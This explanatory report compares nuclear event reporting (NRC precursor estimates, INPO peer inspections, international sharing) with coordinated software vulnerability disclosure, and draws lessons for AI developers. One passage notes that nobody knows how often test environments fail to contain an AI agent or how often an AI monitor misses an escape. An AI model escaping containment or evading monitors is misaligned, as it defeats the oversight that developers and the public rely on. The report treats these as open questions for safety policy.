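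The NRC can also rate a broken machine when there was no storm. Suppose workers discover that diesel A has been broken for 30 days. If the plant loses grid power 0.03 times a year on average, the chance of losing it in those 30 days was about 0.0025. Multiplying this by the extra risk from the broken diesel (0.0024 minus 0.00005) gives about 6 in a million, so the 30 days count as a precursor even though the plant ran normally throughout.

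The result also depends on why diesel A broke. Suppose that one diesel failure in 20 has a cause that disables both machines, such as contaminated fuel. Until someone rules that out, the chance that diesel B will also fail is about 0.07 instead of 0.02, and the conditional core damage probability in the storm rises from 0.0024 to about 0.008. Backup equipment protects a plant much less when the same fault can disable all of it. This is one reason the written report must give the cause of a failure, and a shared cause must be reported even if nothing else about the event requires it.

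In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the coolant. The lining held, but the NRC put the added probability of core damage at about 6 in a thousand, well above the threshold for a significant precursor. A rule based on injuries would have missed the event because nobody was hurt.

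The NRC can make these calculations because it has a computer model of every operating plant, and each model traces many more paths than the tree above. It also has decades of records on how often pumps, valves and generators fail and how often plants lose grid power. The written reports supply much of the other information it needs, including which equipment was unavailable and what could have replaced it. The estimates of human error are the least reliable inputs, and the models can't include kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

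AI developers don't have comparable data yet. Nobody knows how often a test environment fails to contain an agent, or how often an AI monitor misses an escape, and the rates for one model may not apply to its successor. A government could copy the NRC's triggers now, but it would have to collect reports for some time before it could calculate how serious each reported event was.

### Attempts to cut back the calls

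By late October 2026, none of the NRC's recent reforms had changed the duty to report events by phone or in writing. In the July 2026 text of the regulations, the section on phone calls was last amended in March 2023 and the section on written reports in 2007. Part 53, the NRC's newer licensing framework, has a parallel duty to report by phone, set out in eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating commercial nuclear plants*.

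The reporting requirements are likely to change. An executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to undertake a "wholesale revision" of its regulations (Power Magazine, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). In September 2026 the agency proposed a package that would update the requirements for reporting nonemergency events and reduce routine reporting (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). The package was still a proposal on 28 October. The NRC's first major change to its reactor regulations under the order had just become final by then, but it concerns the evidence that companies may use in licence applications (gHale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*).

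The NRC has been relaxing these rules for decades. In February 1980, less than a year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, it gave plants one hour to report any of 12 types of event. Later amendments dropped several categories and allowed more time for others. The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) made the most recent large cut, which targeted reports of events with little or no safety significance.

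In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, petitioned the NRC to abolish all nonemergency calls. The NRC received 16 public comments. Eleven, from the institute and reactor operators, supported the petition, and two, from a private citizen and a nongovernmental organisation, opposed it. The commissioners decided to cut only some of the calls. One of their conditions, according to Sieracki's *50.72 Proposed Rule*, was that the work of gathering, verifying and communicating information about events must not shift from operators to the NRC's inspectors at the plants.

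In June 2024, Furstenau asked the commissioners to approve a draft rule for publication (*Proposed Rule*, 2024). The draft would have ended the requirement to make six of the eleven kinds of nonemergency call, including the one for equipment that contains radioactive material. Federal rules would no longer have required a notice like Millstone's. The NRC's cost analysis assumed that Millstone would keep sending such notices because Connecticut might require them. The September 2026 proposal is a separate rulemaking and need not make the same cuts.

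Supporters of the cuts argue that many calls concern events that are unimportant for safety, need no quick response from the NRC, or can be followed through the agency's existing processes. Fewer calls would give operators more time to deal with the problem itself and leave NRC staff with fewer minor notices to process. Plants would still have to send a written report within 60 days for three of the six kinds of call, so most of the information that other plants learn from would still be reported.

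Some of the strongest objections came from NRC staff, who warned while planning the rule that dropping some notices "could unacceptably degrade" the agency's awareness of significant events and would make those events less visible to the public. Sixty days is a long time for people near a plant to wait to learn that a barrier was out of service. The other three kinds of call, which cover news releases, contaminated people taken to hospital and lost emergency communications, are not automatically followed by a written report, though the staff considered requiring one for the hospital cases.

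The expected savings are also small. The NRC estimated that the industry would save about $3.7 million after set-up costs over 1,431 reactor-years of remaining operation, or roughly $2,600 per reactor per year. The agency itself would save about $4.8 million. Its analysis assumed that the cuts would not affect accident risk or "improvement in knowledge". If the calls help to prevent even one serious accident, that assumption is wrong, and the accident would cost far more than the cuts would save.

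Cutting calls is still much easier to justify than cutting written reports would be, because the written reports contain far more information about how often equipment fails and why. Risk calculations depend on records of those failures, and a separate NRC proposal from July 2026 would let plants use such calculations to show that they can make certain changes without the agency's prior approval.

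## How do nuclear operators learn from one another's events?

A report to the regulator helps other plants only if someone works out what they should change and checks that they have changed it. In the United States, this is mostly the job of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body funded by nuclear operators. They founded it in December 1979, nine months after an accident at the Three Mile Island plant that a timely warning could have prevented.

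### The warning that did not reach Three Mile Island

Water carries heat away from a reactor's core, and in the most common designs high pressure keeps that water from boiling. A tank called the pressuriser regulates the pressure. It has a relief valve that opens when the pressure gets too high and should close when it drops. In September 1977, the relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant stuck open and water began to escape. Emergency pumps were replacing it, but the operators saw the water level in the pressuriser rising, took this to mean the system had plenty of water, and cut the pumps back. The system was still losing water. The level was rising because, as the pressure fell, some of the remaining water turned to steam and pushed the rest up into the pressuriser.

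The mistake did no serious damage, because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and the operators shut off the leak after about 20 minutes. Several people realised how much worse it could have been. The Kemeny Commission's *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1979) describes what happened to their warnings:

- A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, wrote in an internal memo that at full power the same event would quite possibly have uncovered the core. He urged the company to send operators clear instructions. It sent none.
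- An official at the NRC pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake. The NRC did not tell the plants.
- An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the federal government, analysed how the water level could rise while the pressure fell. Babcock & Wilcox, the NRC and the NRC's safety advisers all received his analysis, and none of them passed it on.

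On 28 March 1979, thirteen months after the engineer's memo, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. When they saw the water level in the pressuriser rise, they reduced the emergency pumps' flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak continued for more than two hours, and much of the core was uncovered and badly damaged. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps alone. Too little radiation escaped to have a detectable effect on anyone's physical health, but the commission put the cost of the accident at $1 billion to $2 billion.

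A stricter duty to report would not have helped, because the NRC already knew about Davis-Besse and had investigated it. The commission called the problem a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised and studied safety issues, but nobody resolved them or told the operators who needed to know. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and the company had not informed its customers.

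A warning alone might not have prevented the accident. The commission also blamed poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room, and thought an accident like this was bound to happen. But an operator who had read about Davis-Besse would at least have had a reason to distrust the rising water level.

### How INPO turns events into instructions

According to a chapter INPO wrote for the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO and must send it reports of events, which the other members can read in a shared database. The most urgent reports are due within six working days of the event's discovery, less urgent ones within about a month, and the rest within 90 days. The earlier reports can be tentative, so other plants can learn of a problem before the investigation is finished.

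INPO's staff then screen the events for significance and look for patterns. Software now does some of the sorting. INPO uses AI to label each event by its keywords, as an INPO executive told Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*. Events with lessons for many plants may lead to an INPO Event Report, which has one of four levels:

| Level | What prompts it | What plants must do |
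|---|---|---|
| 1 | Significant events, a critical issue for the industry, or a worsening trend | Act on INPO's recommendations |
| 2 | A concern that affects many plants, even if no single event was significant | Act on INPO's recommendations |
| 3 | Important events with lessons for others | Review the lessons and act where appropriate |
| 4 | Notable trends in equipment failures or human error | Review the analysis and act where appropriate |

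If elevator owners had an organization like INPO, it might use a Level 4 report to tell them that door switches were wearing out sooner than expected. It would use a Level 1 report to tell every owner to inspect the switches and replace the worn ones, and would later send an engineer to open the panel and check whether they had.

Screening event reports is as important as collecting them. In the first minutes of the accident at Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms went off, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. A plant that received an urgent warning about every event at every other plant would have a similar problem.

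In 2016 INPO noticed that reactor operators were making more errors in the basics of their job. It responded with a Level 1 report, "Line of Sight to the Reactor Core", and made more than 20 visits to plants that were contributing to the trend. The Utilities Service Alliance, a cooperative of nuclear operators, sent its own teams to members' plants before INPO arrived to grade them, to find any recommendations the plants had not fully carried out. INPO credits its report and visits with reversing the trend, although it had no comparison group of plants that ignored the advice.

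The NRC also analyses operating experience. After Three Mile Island, it planned a new office to do this, as part of a programme to send lessons back to plants. Even a regulator that receives detailed reports can easily neglect this work. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) found that the agency had no written policies or procedures for the groups that review experience with emergency diesel generators, and that it could miss useful information as a result.

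### Inspections by people who run other plants

INPO inspects each plant about every two years. Full reviews, which follow international rules, traditionally involve 18 to 25 experts. Between full reviews, INPO makes a smaller visit, and it sends more people to plants that are doing badly. The inspectors watch operators handle simulated emergencies and check whether the plant's response to Level 1 and Level 2 reports has worked. They give the plant a grade from 1 (best) to 5 and present their findings to the company's chief executive.

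The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. The commission's *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) shows that the industry does much of the inspecting itself. About a third of a typical team were permanent inspectors, another third were on loan from operators for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and a week or two on writing and review.

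A visiting engineer who runs the same kind of pump at their own plant is hard to mislead and also takes ideas back, so inspections spread lessons that nobody has written down. But they take a lot of labour. INPO has about 300 permanent staff, dozens of employees on loan and an annual budget of about $110 million, and it expected to borrow another 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

### Why companies obey a private body

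INPO calls its Level 1 and Level 2 recommendations mandatory, but it has no legal power to enforce them. Joseph Rees attributes INPO's success to "communitarian regulation" in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard account of how the industry changed after Three Mile Island. Before the accident, each utility behaved like an "island unto itself", according to a passage from Rees quoted in *Changing Business as Usual*. Utilities learned from the accident that one badly run plant could turn the public and the government against all of them.

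This can give a company a reason to publish an incident even if no other company does. In the earlier example of five developers, a company that published an incident lost 3 units and gained nothing from its own disclosure. Suppose now that after a serious accident at any one company, each of the others would lose 100 units through lost business and new restrictions. A company would then gain from publishing if its warning lowered the chance of such an accident by more than 3 percentage points.

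Accidents are rare, and a chief executive under pressure to cut costs may not think about them often. INPO's grades have more immediate consequences. Usually each November, its president takes the chief executives into a private room and tells them every site's grade. Around 2011, about 40% of sites had a 1, the top grade, between 40% and 50% had a 2, and the rest had a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. At dinner, in front of a larger audience, INPO named only the plants with a 1.

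Companies also pay less to insure sites with good grades against damage. Their insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which they own jointly, requires policyholders to belong to INPO or prove that they have equivalent oversight. By 2011 no company had tried to prove equivalent oversight instead, and one that left INPO would probably have risked losing its cover. At that time the insurer could read the grades at INPO's office but could not take copies. Members have since authorised INPO to give the insurer copies of their evaluation reports.

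If a company still won't cooperate, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the company's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership.

The NRC gives these private pressures much of their force. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections, but was not satisfied with the response. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. When the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, proposed a restart plan, a panel of industry figures convened by INPO condemned it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, the case established INPO's reputation within the industry. The case also shows the limits of peer pressure, since years of criticism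 from INPO had not fixed the plant before the NRC closed it.

INPO must also prevent companies from using it to hide violations. When its inspectors find something the law requires a company to report, INPO tells the company. If the company still doesn't report a violation, INPO makes sure the NRC learns of it.

Other industries have considered copying INPO and found it difficult. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, listed some reasons in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015). The nuclear operators had all lived through the same crisis. They mostly served separate regions, so they competed less than other companies do. They also used almost identical technology, so they had few trade secrets to protect. Membership of INPO was never really optional, since its founders presented it to the industry as an ultimatum.

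Recent experience in the nuclear industry supports Ellis's point about secrets. Start-ups developing new kinds of reactor are competing for investors, and INPO is negotiating non-disclosure agreements with some of them before they will talk to it, according to Gallier. AI companies are more like these start-ups than like the utilities of 1979. Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (2026) borrows Rees's image to argue that AI companies increasingly see themselves as hostages of one another. Even if they are right about the shared danger, they may find sharing much harder than the utilities did.

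### Sharing between countries

Operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl explosion. WANO's role worldwide is roughly the same as INPO's in the United States, and INPO runs WANO's regional centre in Atlanta. WANO expects members to carry out the recommendations in its *Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs)*, and visiting teams check whether those recommendations have worked. It also publishes advisory reports that analyse significant events without issuing such instructions.

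Governments have their own reporting system, run jointly by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is part of the United Nations system, and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. National authorities use it to exchange accounts of events at power plants and their causes. Only participants can read the full reports. Wei and Heim note that the IAEA has separate systems for research reactors and for plants that make or process nuclear fuel. Because the systems are separate, each group of readers mostly sees events that could happen at its own facilities.

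The same two agencies created the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990 to help officials explain to the public how severe an event is. The scale runs from 1 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below it. Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and levels 4 to 7 are "accidents", while events with no safety significance are rated 0. The rating depends on harm to people and the environment, damage to barriers inside the plant, and how many layers of protection failed. An event that hurts nobody can therefore reach level 3 if almost nothing was left to prevent an accident. Three Mile Island is rated 5 because its core was damaged, and Chernobyl is rated 7.

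An INES rating gives the public a quick sense of how serious an event was, but it contains almost nothing an engineer could use to decide what to fix. It is also much cruder than the NRC's estimates of how close a plant came to core damage.

Governments also agreed on a rule for emergencies. The Soviet Union did not announce the Chernobyl accident until Swedish monitors detected its radiation two days later. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion. It requires a country to notify the IAEA and any state that could be affected when an accident threatens to send dangerous amounts of radiation across a border.

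Politics can interrupt even well-established sharing. Several utilities moved from WANO's Moscow centre to its Paris centre because of the war between Russia and Ukraine. INPO says increasingly complex American export controls have reduced what it can send to WANO in recent years. American and Chinese AI developers would probably face similar obstacles if they tried to exchange technical details of their failures.

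### The objection to secrecy

INPO keeps its plant evaluations confidential. Its members may not share them with outsiders or use them for competitive advantage, and they are supposed to keep INPO's documents out of lawsuits. When INPO posts a lesson from an inspection for other members, it removes the plant's name.

Critics object that people who live near a reactor have a right to know what its inspectors found. The campaign group Public Citizen compared 56 confidential INPO reports and evaluations it had obtained with the NRC's public assessments of the same plants. INPO's reports, from 1992 and 1993, described problems such as rusted components and unrealistic emergency drills. Public Citizen found that the NRC's public reports mentioned fewer than half of the shortcomings, even though NRC inspectors could see INPO's findings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems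 at Nuclear Plants*. The group accused the NRC of "abandoning tough regulation", according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*.

Public Citizen's anti-nuclear project produced the comparison. INPO measures plants against a standard of excellence, whereas the NRC checks whether they comply with the law, so many of INPO's criticisms would not have been violations. That could explain much of the gap between the two sets of reports, though it is less convincing for rusted safety equipment than for an unimaginative drill.

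Congress had already asked whether the NRC relied too heavily on INPO. Its auditors found no evidence that the NRC substituted INPO's evaluations for its own oversight, but they recommended that the agency publish its warnings about safety problems even when INPO had already alerted the plants, so that the public would have the same information (GAO, 1991). This suggests that the NRC had sometimes left it to INPO to warn plants, and INPO's alerts reached only the operators.

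The industry argues that inspections are useful only if workers speak frankly, which they would not do if outsiders could read the results. The NRC has made a similar argument for keeping INPO's event reports secret. INPO supplies the reports voluntarily, and the NRC says publishing them would make it harder for the government to get such information in future. A federal appeals court sided with the NRC when a Public Citizen project sued for the reports.

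This is a good argument for protecting what workers tell inspectors, but a weaker one for hiding a plant's overall grade, which identifies no individual. Publishing the grades could still do harm, because inspectors might hesitate to give a 4 that would frighten local residents and drive down the company's share price, and managers would have more reason to hide problems from inspectors. The Union of Concerned Scientists, another critic of INPO, has asked whether a body that depends on industry funding can be impartial, and outsiders can't easily check that without seeing the grades.

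The secrecy of INPO's private exchange harms the public less than it would in an industry with no other source of information, because the NRC also publishes event reports.

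## How does coordinated disclosure of a software vulnerability work?

In coordinated disclosure, a software maker learns about a vulnerability before the public does. This is a compromise, because an early public warning helps attackers, but keeping the vulnerability secret leaves users unprotected and gives the maker little reason to fix it quickly.

### From the Morris worm to the 45-day rule

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a program that copied itself between computers on the early internet. It got in through flaws in common programs and easily guessed passwords, and it copied itself so often that machines slowed to a halt. By a common estimate, it reached 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then online. Programmers at several universities soon worked out how to stop it, but they had no central place to send the fix, and many sites had disconnected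 from the network that would have carried it. Later that month DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up a permanent coordination centre, now called CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University.

In its first decade, CERT/CC usually passed reports to the *vendor*, the company or project responsible for the software, and waited for a fix before publishing. Researchers complained that vendors left reports unaddressed. From 1993 they could post on Bugtraq, a mailing list that favoured full disclosure. This meant publishing everything about a vulnerability immediately, often including a working *exploit* (code that uses the vulnerability to break in). Supporters argued that attackers might already know about the flaw and that vendors acted only when embarrassed. Opponents answered that most attackers could not have written the exploit themselves.

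In October 2000, CERT/CC announced a compromise to Bugtraq's readers. It would now publish reported vulnerabilities after 45 days, whether or not a fix existed, except in special circumstances (CERT/CC, 2000). Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, objected in Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days", but he thought CERT/CC would face criticism whatever it did. The new policy settled part of the dispute. Few people now defend unlimited secrecy, and most researchers give vendors some time, so the debate is now mainly about how long vendors should get.

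### The steps

Suppose a company sells software that lets building managers control their elevators over the internet, and a security researcher discovers that anyone can log in without a password. The researcher is the *finder*, the company is the vendor, and the building managers are the users. The case would normally go like this:

1. The researcher confirms the flaw on a test system, without touching a real building's elevators.
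2. The researcher sends the vendor a private report with enough detail to reproduce the problem.
3. The vendor validates the report, checking whether the flaw is real and how much damage it could do.
4. The vendor's engineers write and test a fix.
5. The vendor releases the fix, and building managers install it.
6. The vendor, the researcher or both publish an account of the flaw.

In practice the last two steps overlap. Some managers put off an update until they read why they need it, so publication speeds up installation, but it also endangers managers who still don't install the update.

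Two international standards describe the vendor's role. ISO/IEC 29147 covers dealings with outsiders, such as receiving reports and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers investigating and fixing the flaw inside the company.

The process often stalls at the second step because the finder cannot reach anyone responsible. In July 2026 CISA, the NSA and agencies from Japan, the UK and the Netherlands published advice on setting up disclosure programmes, as Jamison (2026) reported in *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*. A finder who gets no answer can turn to a *coordinator* such as CERT/CC. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, it tries to verify the report, decides whether to take the case, and contacts the vendor itself. It usually sends the vendor and the finder a draft of its notice a week or two before publication.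 Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC may also warn operators of critical infrastructure early if it thinks they are at risk, and it posts the vendor's side of any disagreement.

### Deadlines as bargaining tools

Someone who finds a flaw cannot make the vendor fix it. A deadline for publishing the flaw gives the finder some leverage, because the vendor knows that its customers will read about it on that date and ask where the fix is.

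For more than a decade, Google's researchers let vendors set the schedule. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019), the Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software. In 2010 Google proposed a limit of 60 days for critical flaws, which it described as the longest users should have to wait before they could protect themselves, for example by switching off the affected service (Google, 2010). Google changed the limit to 90 days in 2015.

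Vendors will take a deadline seriously only if they expect the finder to keep to it. CERT/CC sets a 45-day deadline, which it says is already tough for a large organisation, but it negotiates and allows more time when a fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. Project Zero has given vendors 90 days, and by July 2025 it had granted special extensions in only 10 of 2,103 cases. It counted about 97% of its reports since early 2015 as fixed on time. If a vendor refuses to fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes the details immediately, so a vendor gains nothing by dismissing a report to avoid the work.

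From 2021 until November 2026, the team followed a rule known as 90+30. A vendor that released a fix within 90 days got another 30 days of confidentiality so that users could install it. A vendor that missed the deadline got no extra time, unless it had asked for a grace period and could deliver within 14 more days. Suppose a Project Zero researcher reported the elevator flaw on 2 March 2026. The date of publication would depend on the vendor, as the table shows, with CERT/CC's rule and a flat 90-day rule for comparison:

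| What the vendor does | 90+30 | Flat 90 days | CERT/CC's 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases a fix on 18 April (day 47) | 18 May | 31 May | 16 April |
| Releases a fix on 24 May (day 83) | 23 June | 31 May | 16 April |
| Gets a grace period and releases a fix on 10 June (day 100) | 30 June | 31 May | 16 April |
| Misses the deadline and releases a fix on 20 June (day 110) | 31 May | 31 May | 16 April |

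In the last row, building managers and attackers both learn about the flaw on 31 May, 20 days before anyone can install a fix. Until then, the managers can disconnect the remote login and send someone to the machine room instead. In the first two rows, 90+30 rewards the vendor that is on time with 30 days between its fix and the bad publicity. The vendor with a grace period gets only 20, because Project Zero publishes by day 120 at the latest. CERT/CC's default date falls before the fix in every row, although CERT/CC might well agree to wait for a vendor that was only two days away from a fix.

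Critics of disclosure deadlines say that publishing an unfixed flaw endangers the people it is meant to help. Project Zero replies that few vendors miss the deadline and that a typical report contains only one piece of a working attack. It argues that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could have found another way to attack. This argument was reasonable when turning a report into an attack took weeks of expert work, but it is weaker now that AI can do much of that work.

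Project Zero added an early notice to its process in July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the vendor's name, the affected product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. The notice is for companies that build other people's software into their own products. A phone maker, for example, may not know that its chip supplier has a fix ready, which leaves its customers vulnerable. Willis (2025) called the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". The Record reported that the first six entries included two flaws in Windows and one in a Dolby audio decoder. Project Zero was still publishing notices in November 2026, when its *Reporting Transparency* page listed a flaw in Apple's macOS, reported on 30 October with a deadline of 28 January. Even a product's name, however, is more useful to attackers who can have AI search the product's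 code cheaply.

### Measuring skill against luck

A disclosure can end well because everyone did their job or because no attacker happened to be looking. Householder and Spring (2022), in *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?*, proposed a way to tell the difference across many cases. Their model looks only at the order of six events:

- V: the vendor learns about the vulnerability
- F: the fix is ready
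- D: users have deployed the fix
- P: the public learns about the vulnerability
- X: an exploit becomes public
- A: attackers use the vulnerability

Six events can happen in 720 orders. A vendor cannot fix a flaw it doesn't know about, and users cannot install a fix that doesn't exist, so V must come before F and F before D, which leaves 120 orders. The model also assumes that public news of a flaw reaches the vendor at once, so P is followed directly by V if the vendor doesn't already know. Similarly, it assumes that a public exploit immediately tells the public about the flaw, so X is followed directly by P if the public doesn't already know. These assumptions reduce the number of orders to 70, and CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* lists them all.

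The model judges these orders by 12 preferences about which of two events should come first. Nine are that V, F and D should each come before P, X and A. The other three are that the public should learn of the flaw before an exploit appears and before attacks begin, and that a public exploit should come before attacks, since defenders can study it. One order is clearly better than another if it satisfies all the same preferences and at least one more.

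In the example of the elevator vendor that missed its deadline, the order is V, P, F, D, X, A if managers install the late fix before anyone publishes an exploit. This order satisfies 10 of the 12 preferences. It misses two because the public knew before the fix was ready and before managers had installed it. If an exploit and attacks come before the fix, the order is V, P, X, A, F, D, which satisfies only six preferences, all among the previous 10. The vendor was equally late in both cases, and the difference may be pure luck.

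The model therefore calculates how likely each order would be by chance if every possible next event were equally likely. At the start, four events are possible: V, P, X and A. The best order is V, F, D, P, X, A, with a probability of 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2, or 1 in 384. The worst is A, X, P, V, F, D, where attackers strike before anyone else knows. Its probability is 1/4 × 1/3, or 1 in 12, because only one order is possible after the first two events. By chance, the worst order would occur 32 times as often as the best.

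The fix would be ready before a public exploit in a third of cases by chance. Suppose a vendor manages this in 80% of its cases. Its skill is how far it beats chance, as a share of how far it could have beaten it:

(0.80 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.70

A score of 0 means the vendor did no better than luck, and 1 means it always succeeded. The score depends heavily on the assumption that the events are equally likely. For example, if hardly anyone writes exploits for elevator software, even a slow vendor will look skilful.

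Many pairs of orders satisfy different preferences, so neither order is clearly better. The model ranks them by giving more credit for outcomes that chance rarely produces, sometimes with odd results. For example, CERT/CC's table ranks A, V, F, X, P, D above X, P, V, F, D, A. In the first order, attacks begin before the vendor knows about the flaw, and users install the fix last. In the second, someone publishes an exploit without warning, but every user installs the fix before the first attack. Any building manager would prefer the second. The first ranks higher because the vendor had a fix before the flaw became public, which happens by chance only one time in nine, so the ranking is a better measure of how hard an outcome is to achieve than of how much harm results.

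The model also treats deployment as a single moment, CERT/CC acknowledges, although thousands of buildings would install the elevator fix on different days.

### Embargoes among many vendors

When one flaw affects many vendors, each needs time to prepare, and a leak from any of them puts every vendor's customers at risk. They therefore agree to an *embargo*, a period in which they all keep the flaw secret. The best-known example involved Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in the design of processor chips that could let one program read another's passwords from memory. They affected most of the world's computers and phones. Project Zero told Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017, and the embargo grew to include the makers of operating systems and browsers and the largest cloud companies. Project Zero waited 216 days before publishing, instead of its usual 90.

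The companies had planned to publish on 9 January 2018. But Linux is an open-source operating system, so its developers had to change its code in public. Outsiders noticed how urgent and poorly explained the changes were and began to guess the reason. After a press report on 2 January, the companies published the next day, before some of them were ready.

The embargo had also left out many people who needed the warning. Smaller cloud companies and some operating system projects learned of the flaws when the public did and started work months behind the largest firms. Intel later told Congress that it had not informed the US government's cyber response team before the news broke, although *The Wall Street Journal* reported that some of Intel's Chinese customers already knew. CERT/CC, the body created to coordinate such cases, had not been told either. Its first notice advised people to replace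 their processors, but it soon withdrew that advice.

An embargo reduces the risk of attack, but it also limits who can test the fixes. Even after seven months, some of Intel's updates made computers restart without warning, and on 22 January the company asked customers to stop installing them.

Smaller embargoes fail for similar reasons. Jericho (2026), in an essay declaring embargoes dead, points out that some vendors publish their own fix before others are ready. Others release a fix without mentioning the vulnerability, but researchers and attackers routinely compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties, saying that embargoes have led to leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent choices about whom to include.

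OpenAI proposed a way to make those choices in October 2026, after a two-month effort to fix flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of websites. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes the proposal's five stages. First, the *maintainers*, who look after the open-source code, develop and test a fix with the finders and technical partners. Selected companies then get early notice, and governments get it next. In the fourth stage, the maintainers gradually tell more of the organisations that must act. After the fix is released, the group publishes guidance and helps people install it. The maintainers decide which organisations get early notice, based on how many others each can protect, how long it needs and whether it can keep the flaw secret.

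Under these criteria, some smaller cloud companies would have heard about Meltdown and Spectre sooner, and the government would have heard before the press. But every new member makes a leak more likely. OpenAI has asked for advice on how to weigh that risk and warns that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability".

### A common name for every flaw

In a large embargo, or in any big IT department, people need to know that they are talking about the same flaw. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known vulnerability a number. For example, CVE-2026-5194 is a flaw that let attackers forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs the programme with US government funding, and many vendors can assign numbers to flaws in their own products. Security tools, advisories and databases around the world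 use the same numbers.

A CVE number does not show whether attackers have used a flaw, so CISA keeps a much shorter list of those they have, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. A listed vulnerability must have a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear remedy. When CISA started the catalogue in November 2021, it also ordered civilian federal agencies to fix each entry by a set date. Other organisations use it to decide what to fix first, since few can fix everything. The catalogue's weakness is that a flaw normally appears on it only after someone has become a victim and CISA has heard about it. This is one reason some governments now legally require vendors to report exploited vulnerabilities.

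The CVE programme nearly lost its funding in April 2025, when MITRE's $57.8 million contract was about to expire. On the last evening, CISA extended it by 11 months, The Record reported. This led people to look for alternatives. A member of the programme's board announced a non-profit foundation to take over MITRE's work, and Luxembourg's cyber response centre launched a decentralised numbering system, according to The Stack. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* argued that other countries should share the cost of a service the whole world uses.

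A new contract has since removed the expiry date, and the CVE programme appears to have become a protected item in CISA's budget, according to *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (Brumfield, 2026). But one government still pays for it, and a future one could withdraw the funding. Members of Congress planned to write CISA's role into law through the 2027 defence bill, according to *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026). By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could keep the programme from adapting.

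The CVE programme has to adapt to more entries. It had published over 67,000 records in 2026 by mid-September and was forecast to reach 96,000 for the year (O'Flaherty, 2026, *CISA's CVE program shake-up*). The quality of these records matters because one that names the wrong version of a program can leave users wrongly thinking they are safe. Experts were sceptical of CISA's plan to improve quality, noting that it did not address how the records identify software and that CISA had not released the figures needed to measure progress (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*).

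### How AI discovery changed disclosure in 2026

Early in 2026, Anthropic's Claude found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025 (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*). The shortage in coordinated disclosure has shifted from people who can find vulnerabilities to people who can check the reports and fix the vulnerabilities.

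Anthropic's public count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software shows how large the backlog has become:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported, with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

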